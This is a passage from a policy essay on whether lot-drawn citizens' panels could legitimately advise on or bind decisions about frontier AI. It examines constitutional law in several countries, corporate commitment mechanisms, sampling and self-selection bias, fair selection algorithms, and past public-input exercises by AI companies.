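Trial juries are the closest comparison, because courts draw jurors by lot and a jury can send someone to prison. Few people think jurors need to be elected. One reason is that jurors apply a law that others have made. In a burglary trial, the judge tells them what counts as burglary, and they decide whether the defendant did it. Their verdict binds only the parties to that case.

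Jurors have more freedom than this suggests. In an American negligence case, they often decide whether a company took reasonable care, which means deciding how much risk it was entitled to impose on others. They can also acquit a defendant who plainly broke the law, and no court can reverse the acquittal. So people chosen by lot already decide more than facts. But a jury that thinks a ladder was too dangerous only makes one manufacturer pay one customer, and doesn't set the standard for every ladder in the country.

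Judges and central bankers affect many more people, and elected officials usually appoint them. The British government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. The US Federal Reserve has more freedom, because Congress told it to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, among other things, and the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation. Judges who interpret a broad constitutional right may have even more freedom, and critics accuse them of exceeding their authority mostly in those cases.

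An AI panel could fall almost anywhere on this scale.

| Body | What it decides | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trial jury | Whether one defendant broke a law | Legislature and judge |
| AI panel checking a promise | Whether a company ran the tests it had promised | The company or a statute |
| Bank of England | Which interest rate will meet the target | Government |
| AI panel applying a limit | Whether a model's estimated risk is above a fixed figure | Legislature |
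| Federal Reserve | Which interest rate to set, and what "stable prices" means in numbers | Congress, in general terms |
| AI panel choosing the limit | How much catastrophic risk is acceptable | The panel |

The question in the last row leaves the most room for choice. One panel might accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from each new model, and another only one in a million. If companies released 200 such models over ten years, and the risks were independent, the first limit would allow a total risk of about 2% and the second about 0.02%. A court could check whether either panel had followed the procedure, but it could not decide which limit was right, because no earlier rule sets one. People who expected AI to cure their illness might prefer the first limit, and people who expected no benefit might want one below the second.

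Appointed officials have answered questions like this. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk that people living nearby already faced of dying in an accident. Congress had never voted on the figure, so an unelected body isn't ruled out just because it would have wide discretion. But the president had nominated the commissioners, the Senate had confirmed them, and Congress could have changed their goal. Members of a lot-drawn panel wouldn't be nominated or confirmed in this way, but legislators could still have the power to overrule the panel. That power matters more when the panel has more discretion.

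This complicates the advice in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* that assemblies are well suited to stating how much risk a society will accept. They may well be, if the test is whether ordinary people are competent to discuss the question, but a binding answer to this question also needs the most authorisation. A panel could recommend an acceptable level of risk, and the legislature could adopt it. Later panels could then apply that level, and their decisions could be binding in much the way a jury's verdict is.

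### Germany's chain of legitimation

German constitutional law spells out what authorisation requires more fully than most. Under Article 20 of the Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people. In a 1990 judgment on whether foreign residents could vote for Hamburg's district assemblies, the Federal Constitutional Court required an unbroken chain of legitimation from the people to every body and official that exercises state authority. For instance, voters elect a parliament, the parliament elects a chancellor, and ministers appoint civil servants. The court applied this requirement to official acts that decide something, but not to merely preparatory or consultative work, so an advisory panel on AI would raise little difficulty.

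The court distinguishes authorisation of the person, which an official can get through appointment, from authorisation of the content of their decisions, which can come from detailed laws and a minister's instructions. Strength in one can partly compensate for weakness in the other. A lottery provides almost no authorisation of the person, so a panel that makes binding decisions would have to compensate with a precise statute and close supervision.

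Two later judgments suggest how far that could go. In 1995 the court considered a Schleswig-Holstein law that let arbitration boards settle disputes between public employers and their staff. It held that where a matter substantially affected the state's duties to the public, the board could only recommend, and an official answerable to parliament had to have the final say. The court was more flexible in 2002, in a case about regional water associations. It allowed self-governing bodies outside the ordinary administration to make binding decisions if a statute defined their tasks and powers clearly enough and properly authorised officials supervised them.

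A panel that checked whether developers had met a statutory test might fit within the 2002 judgment. However, its members would come from outside the industry, while the water associations were governed largely by those they served. A panel free to decide what risk Germans should bear looks much more like what the court rejected in 1995. Amending the constitution might not be enough to allow it, since Article 79 forbids amendments that affect the principles in Article 20. No court has decided whether a lot-drawn panel would affect those principles.

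German law also favours election over lot in choosing lay judges for criminal courts, who sit beside professional judges and vote on guilt and sentence. Local councils draw up lists of candidates, a committee elects the lay judges from those lists, and their sitting days are then assigned by lot. When a committee in Frankfurt drew the names by lot instead, the Federal Court of Justice held in 1984 that this was not the election the statute required.

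### American appointments and delegation

Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so American law matters most in practice. The main legal obstacle to a binding federal panel is the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which requires the president to nominate the principal officers of the United States and the Senate to confirm them. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser officers, but the clause doesn't give anyone the power to appoint by lottery.

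In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be appointed in one of these ways. Congressional leaders had chosen most of the voting members of the Federal Election Commission, so the commission could not make rules or enforce the law. But the court let it keep its essentially investigative and informative powers, because they resembled those of a congressional committee. Under this ruling, a lot-drawn panel that inspected AI companies and reported to Congress would probably be allowed, but one that vetoed releases would not.

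A head of department could formally appoint the people drawn by lot. But if the law required the official to accept those names, a court might well find that this was not an appointment. Letting the official choose from a longer list would make the appointment look more genuine, but a president friendly to the companies could then keep awkward people off the panel. It is hard to see how any drafting could fully satisfy both the clause, which requires an official to choose, and the purpose of the lottery, which is to stop officials from choosing.

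Panel members might not be officers at all. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the court treated an officer as someone with a continuing position and significant authority. In 1879 it had held that a surgeon whom the government occasionally called on to examine pensioners was not an officer. Members who served for a month on a single question could argue that they were more like the surgeon, or like jurors. The argument is weaker if the panel is permanent and only its members change.

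If members are not officers, they may count as private citizens, and Congress cannot simply hand government power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the court struck down a law that let most coal producers set wages and hours for the rest, calling this delegation "in its most obnoxious form". The producers had an interest in the outcome, which panel members should not have. But the court has usually upheld private involvement where a government agency kept control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a private company's role in helping to run a telecoms subsidy because the company was subordinate to the agency.

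The breadth of the question is less of a problem. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but courts interpret this requirement generously. In 2001 the Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on air pollution at whatever level was needed to protect public health. Congress could probably tell a federal agency to keep the catastrophic risk from AI acceptably low and let the agency choose the figure. Courts would be much more likely to ask who had appointed the people choosing it.

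The simplest solution is to let the panel propose decisions and have an appointed official approve them. The panel would then be advisory, and if it advised the president or an agency, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 would normally apply. The act limits such committees to advice unless a statute or the president provides otherwise. Each committee needs a charter, a balanced membership, public meetings in most cases and a federal official present. The charter lapses after two years unless the government renews it.

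A lottery fits the act's requirement of balance well. It also helps the government meet its duty under the act to prevent the appointing authority or special interests from improperly influencing the advice. The act also includes a weak duty to respond. When a committee that advises the president publishes a report, the president has a year to tell Congress what action will follow, or why none will. A year is a long time in AI, but Congress could shorten it for a particular panel without raising a constitutional question.

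American states can give lot-drawn panels more authority than the federal government can, because the Appointments Clause does not apply to states. A state could amend its constitution to give such a panel the final say on AI, as Michigan did for redistricting, though Congress could override the result.

### Belgium's constitution

Belgium has more experience than most countries in giving lot-drawn citizens a formal place in government, but its constitution prevents them from making law. Under Article 33, all powers come from the nation and must be exercised as the constitution lays down. Article 36 gives federal lawmaking power to the king and the two houses of parliament together. Parliament therefore can't transfer that power to a panel by passing an ordinary law.

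The parliament of the Brussels region has worked within these limits. Its deliberative committees bring together 45 residents drawn by lot and 15 members of parliament, who discuss a question and write recommendations together but vote separately. The residents' secret vote is consultative, and only the politicians' public vote has legal effect. Politicians who reject a proposal that most of the residents supported have to explain why. Similarly, the parliament in the German-speaking region has to discuss the panels' recommendations but can reject them.

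Belgium could amend its constitution to allow binding panels, and its amendment procedure would authorise them unusually clearly. The outgoing parliament names the articles it wants to open for revision, which dissolves both houses. After an election, the new parliament can change those articles by a two-thirds majority. Voters would thus have a chance to object before a panel gained power over them, although the election would also be about many other subjects.

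### Whether a company can bind itself

Companies could act sooner than legislatures. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) proposes milestones for organisations that want to make difficult decisions about AI more legitimate. A developer that wanted to go beyond consultation could give a lot-drawn panel a legal right to stop a release. It could do this in several ways, but each would leave the developer some means of avoiding the panel's decision.

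An AI company could sign a contract with an independent foundation that ran the panel, promising not to release any model above a certain capability without the panel's approval. If the company broke the promise, the foundation could sue. But a court might award damages instead of blocking the release, and the foundation would find it hard to prove what it had lost. The contract could set a large penalty in advance, though American courts may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment. The two sides could also agree to change the contract, so the foundation would have to be funded independently of the company.

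A provision in the company's charter would be stronger. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people. Directors and shareholders can usually amend a charter, but the company could issue a special share to the foundation and require the foundation's consent to any change. Anthropic did something similar in 2023 when it gave a trust a special class of shares with the right to elect some of the company's directors. Panel members who took over a board's powers might also take on a director's legal duties to shareholders, which would be hard to reconcile with judging on behalf of the public.

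Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known precedent for a company letting outsiders make final decisions. In the board's 2019 charter, Meta, then called Facebook, promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so could break the law, but only to consider its wider policy recommendations. The company kept control of the rules, roughly as legislatures do when they leave individual cases to juries.

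A less obvious method relies on California's SB 53, which lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer doesn't follow its own published safety framework. If a company wrote a panel's veto into its framework, the state would therefore have a reason to enforce the veto. The company could remove the veto later, but it would have to publish and justify the change. A $1 million penalty would not deter a large developer by itself, but the publicity might.

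All these methods depend on the company's existing right to decide whether to release its own model. It can share that right with a panel, a foundation or anyone else without outside consent. If the panel blocks a release, other people lose a product they generally had no right to demand. But a company can't give away rights that belong to others, so the panel would have no authority over its competitors. If several rivals agreed to let one panel set their pace, they might need protection from competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

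The position is different when the panel approves a model. Suppose the model then helps someone attack a hospital. The patients did not authorise the company to put them at risk, so the company had no such permission to pass on to the panel. The panel's approval might be evidence that the company had been careful, but the company could not treat it as the patients' consent or use it to excuse itself from any law that protects them.

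## Whom a lot-drawn panel represents

Voters do not choose the members of a lot-drawn panel, so its defenders usually say that the panel represents voters because its members resemble them. Political theorists call this descriptive representation. Resemblance alone does not give anyone the right to decide, but it could make a panel's views good evidence of what the public would think about frontier AI if everyone had time to study it. Both a government taking a panel's advice and people bound by a panel's decisions would want to know how good that evidence is.

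### The luck of the draw

Suppose organisers draw 150 adults purely at random, all of them agree to serve, and they vote before discussing anything. If half the public supports a limit on training, the share of supporters on the panel will be within about 8 percentage points of 50% in 95 draws out of 100. The margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of the public in favour and *n* is the number of members. A proposal that only 45% of the public backs has roughly a one in ten chance of winning a majority on the panel.

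| Members | 95% margin at 50% support, in points | Chance that a proposal with 45% public support wins a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 | about 1 in 5 |
| 150 | 8.0 | about 1 in 10 |
| 500 | 4.4 | about 1 in 90 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | about 1 in 1,500 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many members. Most real panels are at the small end of this table. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that the median panel in the OECD's collection has 40 members and that only six panels have more than 800. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who first proposed such bodies, suggested about 1,000.

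A legislature can allow for sampling error when a panel advises it. If 150 people split 78 to 72 on a limit, legislators learn little about which side an informed public would take, but they can still use the panel's arguments. If the panel's simple majority were binding, the same vote would make the limit law without a legislature to weigh the result, even though another draw might have rejected it.

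In *How representative is it really?*, an exchange of letters with Spada and Peixoto, Kyle Redman, who designs and runs panels, replies that his panels adopt a proposal only if 80% of members support it. That rule works well against false majorities, since even on a panel of 40, a proposal with 45% public support would pass less than once in 100,000 draws. But a proposal that 70% of the public backs would get the necessary 120 votes on a panel of 150 only about once in 260 draws.

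A rule requiring 80% agreement favours whatever happens when the panel fails to reach it. It favours the developer if the developer may release a model unless 80% of members object, and delay if release needs 80% approval. Spada and Peixoto also worry that the search for consensus discourages criticism and leads to shallow agreements.

### One panel is one discussion

Panel members vote after weeks of discussion, which adds a source of error that opinion polls don't have. One persuasive speaker or confusing briefing can move the whole panel, and enlarging the panel does not average this out. Spada and Peixoto compare a panel to one treated group in a medical trial. They would estimate what an informed public would decide by recruiting a large sample, dividing it at random into several panels, running the same process in each and averaging the results.

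Suppose, with invented numbers, that chance events in the discussion typically move a panel's result by five points in either direction. A single panel of 600 would then have a margin of error of about 11 points, while four separate panels of 150 would together have a margin of about 6.

Averaging the results of several panels is easy if they all vote on the same fixed options, but very hard if each writes its own proposals. "May this company release this model?" is a fixed question, so several panels could answer it independently. A law that gave panels a veto could require, for example, three out of four to agree. Using a single panel is easier to defend when it suggests rules, because others will examine those rules before they take effect.

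### People who refuse

Larger panels don't correct the bias that arises when one side refuses invitations more often than the other. Suppose the public is evenly split on an AI slowdown and organisers invite 20,000 people at random. If 2% of the 10,000 supporters and 4% of the 10,000 sceptics accept, then 200 supporters and 400 sceptics volunteer. A panel drawn at random from these volunteers will be about one-third supporters. Inviting ten times as many people produces 2,000 supporters and 4,000 sceptics, which is the same proportion. A larger panel would tend to match that one-third share more closely, even though half the public supports a slowdown.

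Actual acceptance rates are close to those in the example. Spada and Peixoto found a median of 4% among the 343 panels in the OECD data that reported a usable figure, and 90% of those panels had rates below 11%. Two Irish assemblies had rates of 10% and 7.5%, and one in Georgia had 44%. The figures are hard to compare because organisers count differently. Organisers of the UK's 2017 assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 55% expressed interest but only 23% agreed to enter the draw.

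A low acceptance rate does not skew a panel's views if people refuse for reasons unrelated to its subject. The political scientist Vincent Jacquet found six kinds of reason, including other commitments, a dislike of public meetings, doubts about one's own competence, and a belief that panels change nothing. Some of these could easily be correlated with views about AI. A person who thinks the powerful ignore everyone else may both distrust AI companies and decline the invitation. Nobody knows how large this bias would be on an AI panel, or even its direction, since people who fear AI might be the most eager to attend.

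Paying members more would help some people accept an invitation. Redman mentions a proposed Australian assembly that would pay 3,000 Australian dollars for eight weekend meetings. Giving the panel binding power might persuade people who think advice is pointless, but it would also attract people with a stake in the result. Compulsory service, which Bagg favours, would reduce the bias but probably not remove it. Spada and Peixoto note that American juries still have too many white, older and more educated members, even though service is mandatory.

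Organisers could also ask volunteers what they think of AI and set quotas to match public opinion, which they would need to know first. The September polls by CBS and Quinnipiac differed by 22 points on support for stopping or slowing down AI, so the choice of poll would shift 22 seats on a panel of 100.

Organisers also cannot keep adding quotas. With five equal groups each for age, income, education and region, and two for sex, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel with just one person from each would need 1,250 members. A smaller panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but hardly any young women.

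The public seems to care about such imbalances. Spada and Peixoto cite an experiment in which 1,308 Irish adults read about a parliament's decision that went against their own view. They thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept the result, if a representative panel had advised the parliament. This gain fell by about half when the opposing side was over-represented on the panel by five points, and disappeared at 20 points. The invented panel above over-represents sceptics by 17 points, so it might gain little acceptance among supporters of a slowdown even if it only advised.

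### Choosing among the volunteers

Many different panels will usually meet the quotas organisers set. Older software added members one at a time and stopped at the first panel that met them. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues found in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021) that this left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection, especially those with several over-represented traits. In one draw with 1,727 volunteers and 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%, but at least one person's was 0.03% or less.

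Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It raised the lowest chance in that draw to 2.6%. It works in four steps:

1. The software finds some panels that meet every quota.
2. It calculates how likely each of those panels should be for the volunteers' chances to be as equal as possible.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would make the chances more equal, adds it to the list and repeats the calculation.
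4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel from the list using the calculated probabilities.

Suppose six people volunteer for a two-person panel that must have one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Ana and Bea are women with degrees, and Carl and Dev are men without. Eve is a woman without a degree, and Finn is a man with one. Five panels are possible, because Ana or Bea can serve with Carl or Dev, but Eve can serve only with Finn. If all five panels were equally likely, Eve and Finn would each have a 20% chance of being chosen and everyone else 40%. LEXIMIN would raise the chance of Eve and Finn's panel to one in three, which would give all six people the same chance.

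It could do this with only three panels, pairing Ana with Carl, Bea with Dev and Eve with Finn. Ana would then never serve with Dev. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, report that real draws have the same fault, because the software spreads the probability over only a few panels. Their version keeps the chances equal but makes the draw as random as possible, so in the example it would use all five panels. Their methods tended to produce panels with a wider mix of trait combinations. A less predictable draw also makes it harder for a company to work out in advance whom to influence.

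All of this equalises chances only among volunteers. A year before LEXIMIN, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues tried to correct for refusals as well, in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). They gave each volunteer a weight of 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that such a person accepts an invitation. In the slowdown example, each supporter's weight would be 1/0.02, or 50, and each sceptic's would be 25. The 200 supporters would then have the same total weight as the 400 sceptics, 10,000, so each side would get half the seats.

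Finding *q* is difficult. Flanigan and colleagues estimated it by comparing volunteers with people in a general survey. This can work for traits that both datasets record, such as age and education. If the datasets do not record views on AI, a supporter and a sceptic who are otherwise alike will get the same weight, and the bias will remain. The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of accepting, so it can't bring in people who would always refuse.

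Quotas also give people a reason to lie. In the draw described at the start, a graduate could have raised their chance of selection from 7% to 20% by hiding their degree. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) treats resistance to such lies as a goal alongside equal chances and openness about the draw. Spada and Peixoto think better algorithms can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Organisers of a binding panel would have good reason to check people's documents, because a company with a stake in the outcome could coach its supporters on what to claim.

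Spada and Peixoto conclude that organisers should stop justifying panels as representative of everyone. They would rather use panels to bring in particular groups that existing institutions leave out, or to keep organised minorities from dominating a decision. Redman describes panels as "broadly representative – just not statistically representative". Broad representation is probably enough for advice, where one well-explained objection can change a minister's mind even if few people share it, but it is a weak basis for a binding vote, where the number of people on each side decides the result.

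### A one in 5,600 chance

The sociologist Fredrik Engelstad, whom Flanigan and colleagues quote, considers the equal chance of serving "the strongest normative argument in favour of sortition". That chance is usually tiny. If a country with 50 million adults fills 150 seats a year, someone eligible for 60 years has about a one in 5,600 chance of ever serving. Giving everyone one turn on average would take more than 830,000 seats a year, or about 5,600 panels of 150.

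Even a small chance of being selected can express equal status. A billionaire and a cleaner get the same invitation, and nobody can refuse either of them a place because of who they are. That equal status has some value, and selection software that gave certain volunteers almost no chance undermined it.

But equal status is different from equal influence. Everyone who votes in an election has the same small effect on the result, whereas a lottery gives a few people a large effect and the rest none. People's chances of serving aren't equal in practice either, as Kolodny pointed out. If 4% of people accept invitations, someone who would always accept has about a one in 220 chance of serving over a lifetime, and someone who could never accept has no chance.

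People who aren't selected keep their full share of control through elections if the panel only advises. If its decisions are binding and no elected body can overrule them, these people give up some of that control in exchange for having had a one in 5,600 chance of casting one of 150 votes. Giving everyone an equal chance of selection protects people from being excluded, but it does less to make up for the control they lose.

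### Which public

Organisers also have to decide whose names go into the draw. Under one principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Under another, everyone subject to the resulting rules should. These two groups are much the same for a local bus lane but very different for frontier AI.

Suppose Congress created a panel to limit the training of AI models. Only a few companies would have to obey the limit, but the laws behind it govern everyone in the United States, so the principle about rules supports drawing the panel from people who live there. Only the principle about effects would give a claim to a clerk in Nairobi whose job the next model might replace, or to a patient in Delhi waiting for a drug it might help discover.

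The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to limit. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it is made, so the principle has to include everyone it might affect, which could be the whole world. Including that many people sounds much less absurd for a technology whose makers warn that it could endanger everyone than for a bus lane. The principle would also include children and people not yet born, who cannot serve on a panel drawn by lot.

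The principle about rules also has an awkward result. The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer models in Europe, so they have to follow rules that American voters had no part in making. If an American panel allowed a dangerous model, the rest of the world would share the danger without having had a say.

The choice of population strongly affects who sits on the panel. A global panel of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and only four from the United States. Congress might listen to such a panel but would be very unlikely to let it overrule American law.

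Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue for a global panel because, they say, power over AI is now global and national rules mostly react to harm after it happens. DemocracyNext (DemNext) objects that "there is no public authority with teeth" at the global level, and instead proposes local assemblies and assemblies that feed into EU policy. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the panels only advise. A national panel could hear from foreigners, or a legislature could consult a global panel, without giving anyone power over people who never accepted it.

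### The Global Assembly of 2021

The 2021 Global Assembly drew 100 members from around the world to consider how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis. Its organisers called them a "snapshot" of the world's population. No list of the world's people exists, so the organisers used satellite imagery to choose places at random. Local organisations then found candidates near each place, and a further draw produced a group that matched the world's population on traits such as sex and age. Who became a candidate therefore depended partly on whom the local organisations could reach.

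Each seat stood for about 80 million people, so most countries had no member. The group could reflect a range of human circumstances, but four or five people from a region were too few to show what people there thought.

Members also had unequal opportunities to take part. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), found that translation varied in quality and that translators often lacked time to explain nuance and context. It also suggested that the organisers' framing of the question might have drawn attention to cutting emissions instead of adapting to climate change, which could have suited richer people better. The organisers' own report acknowledged that English speakers had easier access to information. A panel's makeup can therefore match the population's while some members find it much harder than others to influence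 the result.

Members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks on the process and wrote a declaration, which the organisers presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. No government had to act on it. If a panel with those inequalities had been able to block AI models, a developer or government that the panel ruled against would have had good grounds to contest the decision.

A successor global assembly began on January 17, 2026 with 105 members, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. Patel and Wilson had expected it to start discussing AI in early 2026, but its members were asked about food and climate change.

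### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to connect many local discussions to international talks instead of relying on one global panel. Its white paper, published on July 6, 2026, asks governments and the UN to create "docking points", places in the official process where officials would hear and consider public panels' conclusions. It also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and cross-border deliberation. On the five-degree scale, a docking point would raise a panel's conclusions from an opinion to one that officials had at least promised to consider. If officials also had to give reasons for rejecting those conclusions, they would have a duty to respond.

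The campaign had good access to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7. It sent a written submission beforehand, set out in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), and launched the white paper at an official side event. *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (University of Sheffield, 2026) describes a companion collection of more than 80 exercises in public participation on AI, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. These exercises recruited people in different ways and asked them different questions, so the participants cannot be treated as a single sample. The collection is more useful as a record of methods and of concerns that officials might otherwise miss.

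The UN dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the forum as only partly open, with barriers that make it harder for civil society to take part meaningfully. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the co-chairs' four points of emerging agreement, which include "multistakeholder engagement" but not citizens' assemblies. Multistakeholder engagement brings in organisations that argue for an interest or a cause, while a lottery is meant to reach people who belong to none of them.

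The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and Connected by Data (2026), the campaign's interim secretariat, hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to it. At the end of July, the next steps had no dedicated budget. If anyone can organise an assembly, as anyone could in 2021, the participants will be whoever an enthusiastic local group managed to attract. Hundreds of such meetings could show that a problem recurs in many countries, but not what share of people wants a slowdown, so the UN should not add up their votes to estimate that share.

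### Consultations that AI models summarise

Landemore's three-tier plan would begin with a consultation through AI companies' chatbots. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in one week. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. But these respondents all used one company's product and chose to answer, and a large sample doesn't correct for either bias.

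Landemore compares the likely gaps in the draft to those in early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. That is a reason to start with an imperfect draft and keep revising it, but the draft still doesn't represent the people it left out.

The summary adds a second bias. Landemore reports that The Economist compared the apparent values of 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey, and they tended to compress the range of moral views. A model summarising millions of answers has to group similar ones, and its values could affect which ones it treats as similar. Suppose 9% of people want AI kept out of religious teaching and 6% fear it will weaken duties to parents. A model might merge both groups into a line about "cultural concerns"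 while giving privacy, which 8% mentioned, a principle of its own.

Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, because their disagreements would leave a record that people could inspect. This would help less if the models shared a bias, as The Economist's comparison suggests many do. Organisers could also have people sort 1,000 randomly chosen answers by hand and compare the results with the models' summary. With that many answers, they would notice if the summary had left out a view held by 9% of respondents. Publishing the answers, with personal details removed, would let critics write rival summaries.

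With those checks, such a consultation could give a panel a wide range of demands to consider, and members could reject any they found unconvincing after discussion. It would be a poor source of binding rules, because the companies would be collecting and summarising the public's views on how to govern those same companies. Also, if they trained new models to follow the resulting constitution, any bias in the old models could pass through the constitution into the new ones.

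## What lay panels on AI have done, and what they can judge

As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model to follow rules that members of the public wrote. Other companies, a government and a university have also asked ordinary people about AI. These exercises give some evidence of what a lot-drawn panel could judge, but none is known to have decided whether a company could train or release a frontier model.

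| Year | Organisers | Participants | Selection | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project, with OpenAI | 1,000 Americans | Survey sample | Which AI risks matter most |
| 2023 | Anthropic and Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 Americans | Survey sample | Rules for a chatbot |
| 2023 | Meta and Stanford | 1,545 people in four countries | Survey samples | How chatbots should treat users |
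| 2024 | Belgian government | 60 Belgians | Lottery | AI in the European Union |
| 2024 | Meta and Stanford | 887 people in five countries | Survey samples | Personalised AI agents |
| 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Varied recruits who could read English | Which chatbot answers are best |
| 2025 | EPFL, a Swiss university | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | Lottery | AI in Switzerland |
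| 2025 | Meta, Stanford and five other companies | 503 people in India and the US | Survey samples | What AI agents may do |

### A constitution from the public

Anthropic's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, is a nonprofit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited a group that matched American adults on age, gender, income and region. They turned away anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. A trial without this filter had produced poor data, even though the researchers had tried to explain the subject.

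Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything their training method could not use, which left 275 statements. Software then divided the voters into two groups according to their opinions. It scored each statement by multiplying the level of support in one group by the level in the other, so 90% support in one and 50% in the other would give 0.45. The cut-off was about 0.72, roughly the score for 85% support in both groups, so a majority could not push through a rule that most of the minority disliked.

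About half the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in the one Anthropic was using. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and tended to describe good behaviour instead of listing things to avoid.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the company's and the other the public's. The models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the company's model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the public's rules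 did little damage, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted.

Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It did not repeat the process for the new constitution it published in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote that document. The model and a few outside experts contributed, but Claude's tens of millions of users did not.

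### OpenAI's consultations

In June 2023 OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to a survey about AI risks. Participants compared pairs of statements about how to make AI safe, and could add their own. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that they ranked good oversight above any particular danger. Among the dangers, their top concern was that people would rely too much on something they didn't understand. They ranked a call to scrap regulation last.

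The organisers had removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, so nobody could vote to stop AI development. According to the Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI responded by sending the poll to some ChatGPT users, meeting six participants at a roundtable and saying it was considering the findings.

OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team found rules for chatbots, even on vaccines, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. But many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. OpenAI promised to set up a team to build public input into its models. Landemore,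 who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

The new team published its first results in August 2025. Participants ranked four answers to each of several prompts, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

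OpenAI made some changes to the Model Spec in response, postponed others and rejected some. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists tailored political content and erotica as the two public preferences OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI had chosen the prompts, and it did not ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they meant.

### Meta's forums

Meta has gone further than its rivals in getting people to discuss AI with each other. Its Community Forums are deliberative polls run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer the same survey before and after meeting in small groups by video.

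For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people who had signed up for its survey panels. Nearly 4,000 of those who expressed interest received an invitation, and 1,545 took part over one weekend. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared these participants with 1,108 people who answered the surveys but did not join the discussions.

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, they overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, as long as users knew. Meta says the forum also helped its designers choose a more neutral default style for AI agents. At the industry-wide forum in November 2025, participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of letting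 them handle complex medical or financial ones, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. They were more willing to trust an agent that needed a person's final approval. Another forum that month was about AI wearables, such as smart glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

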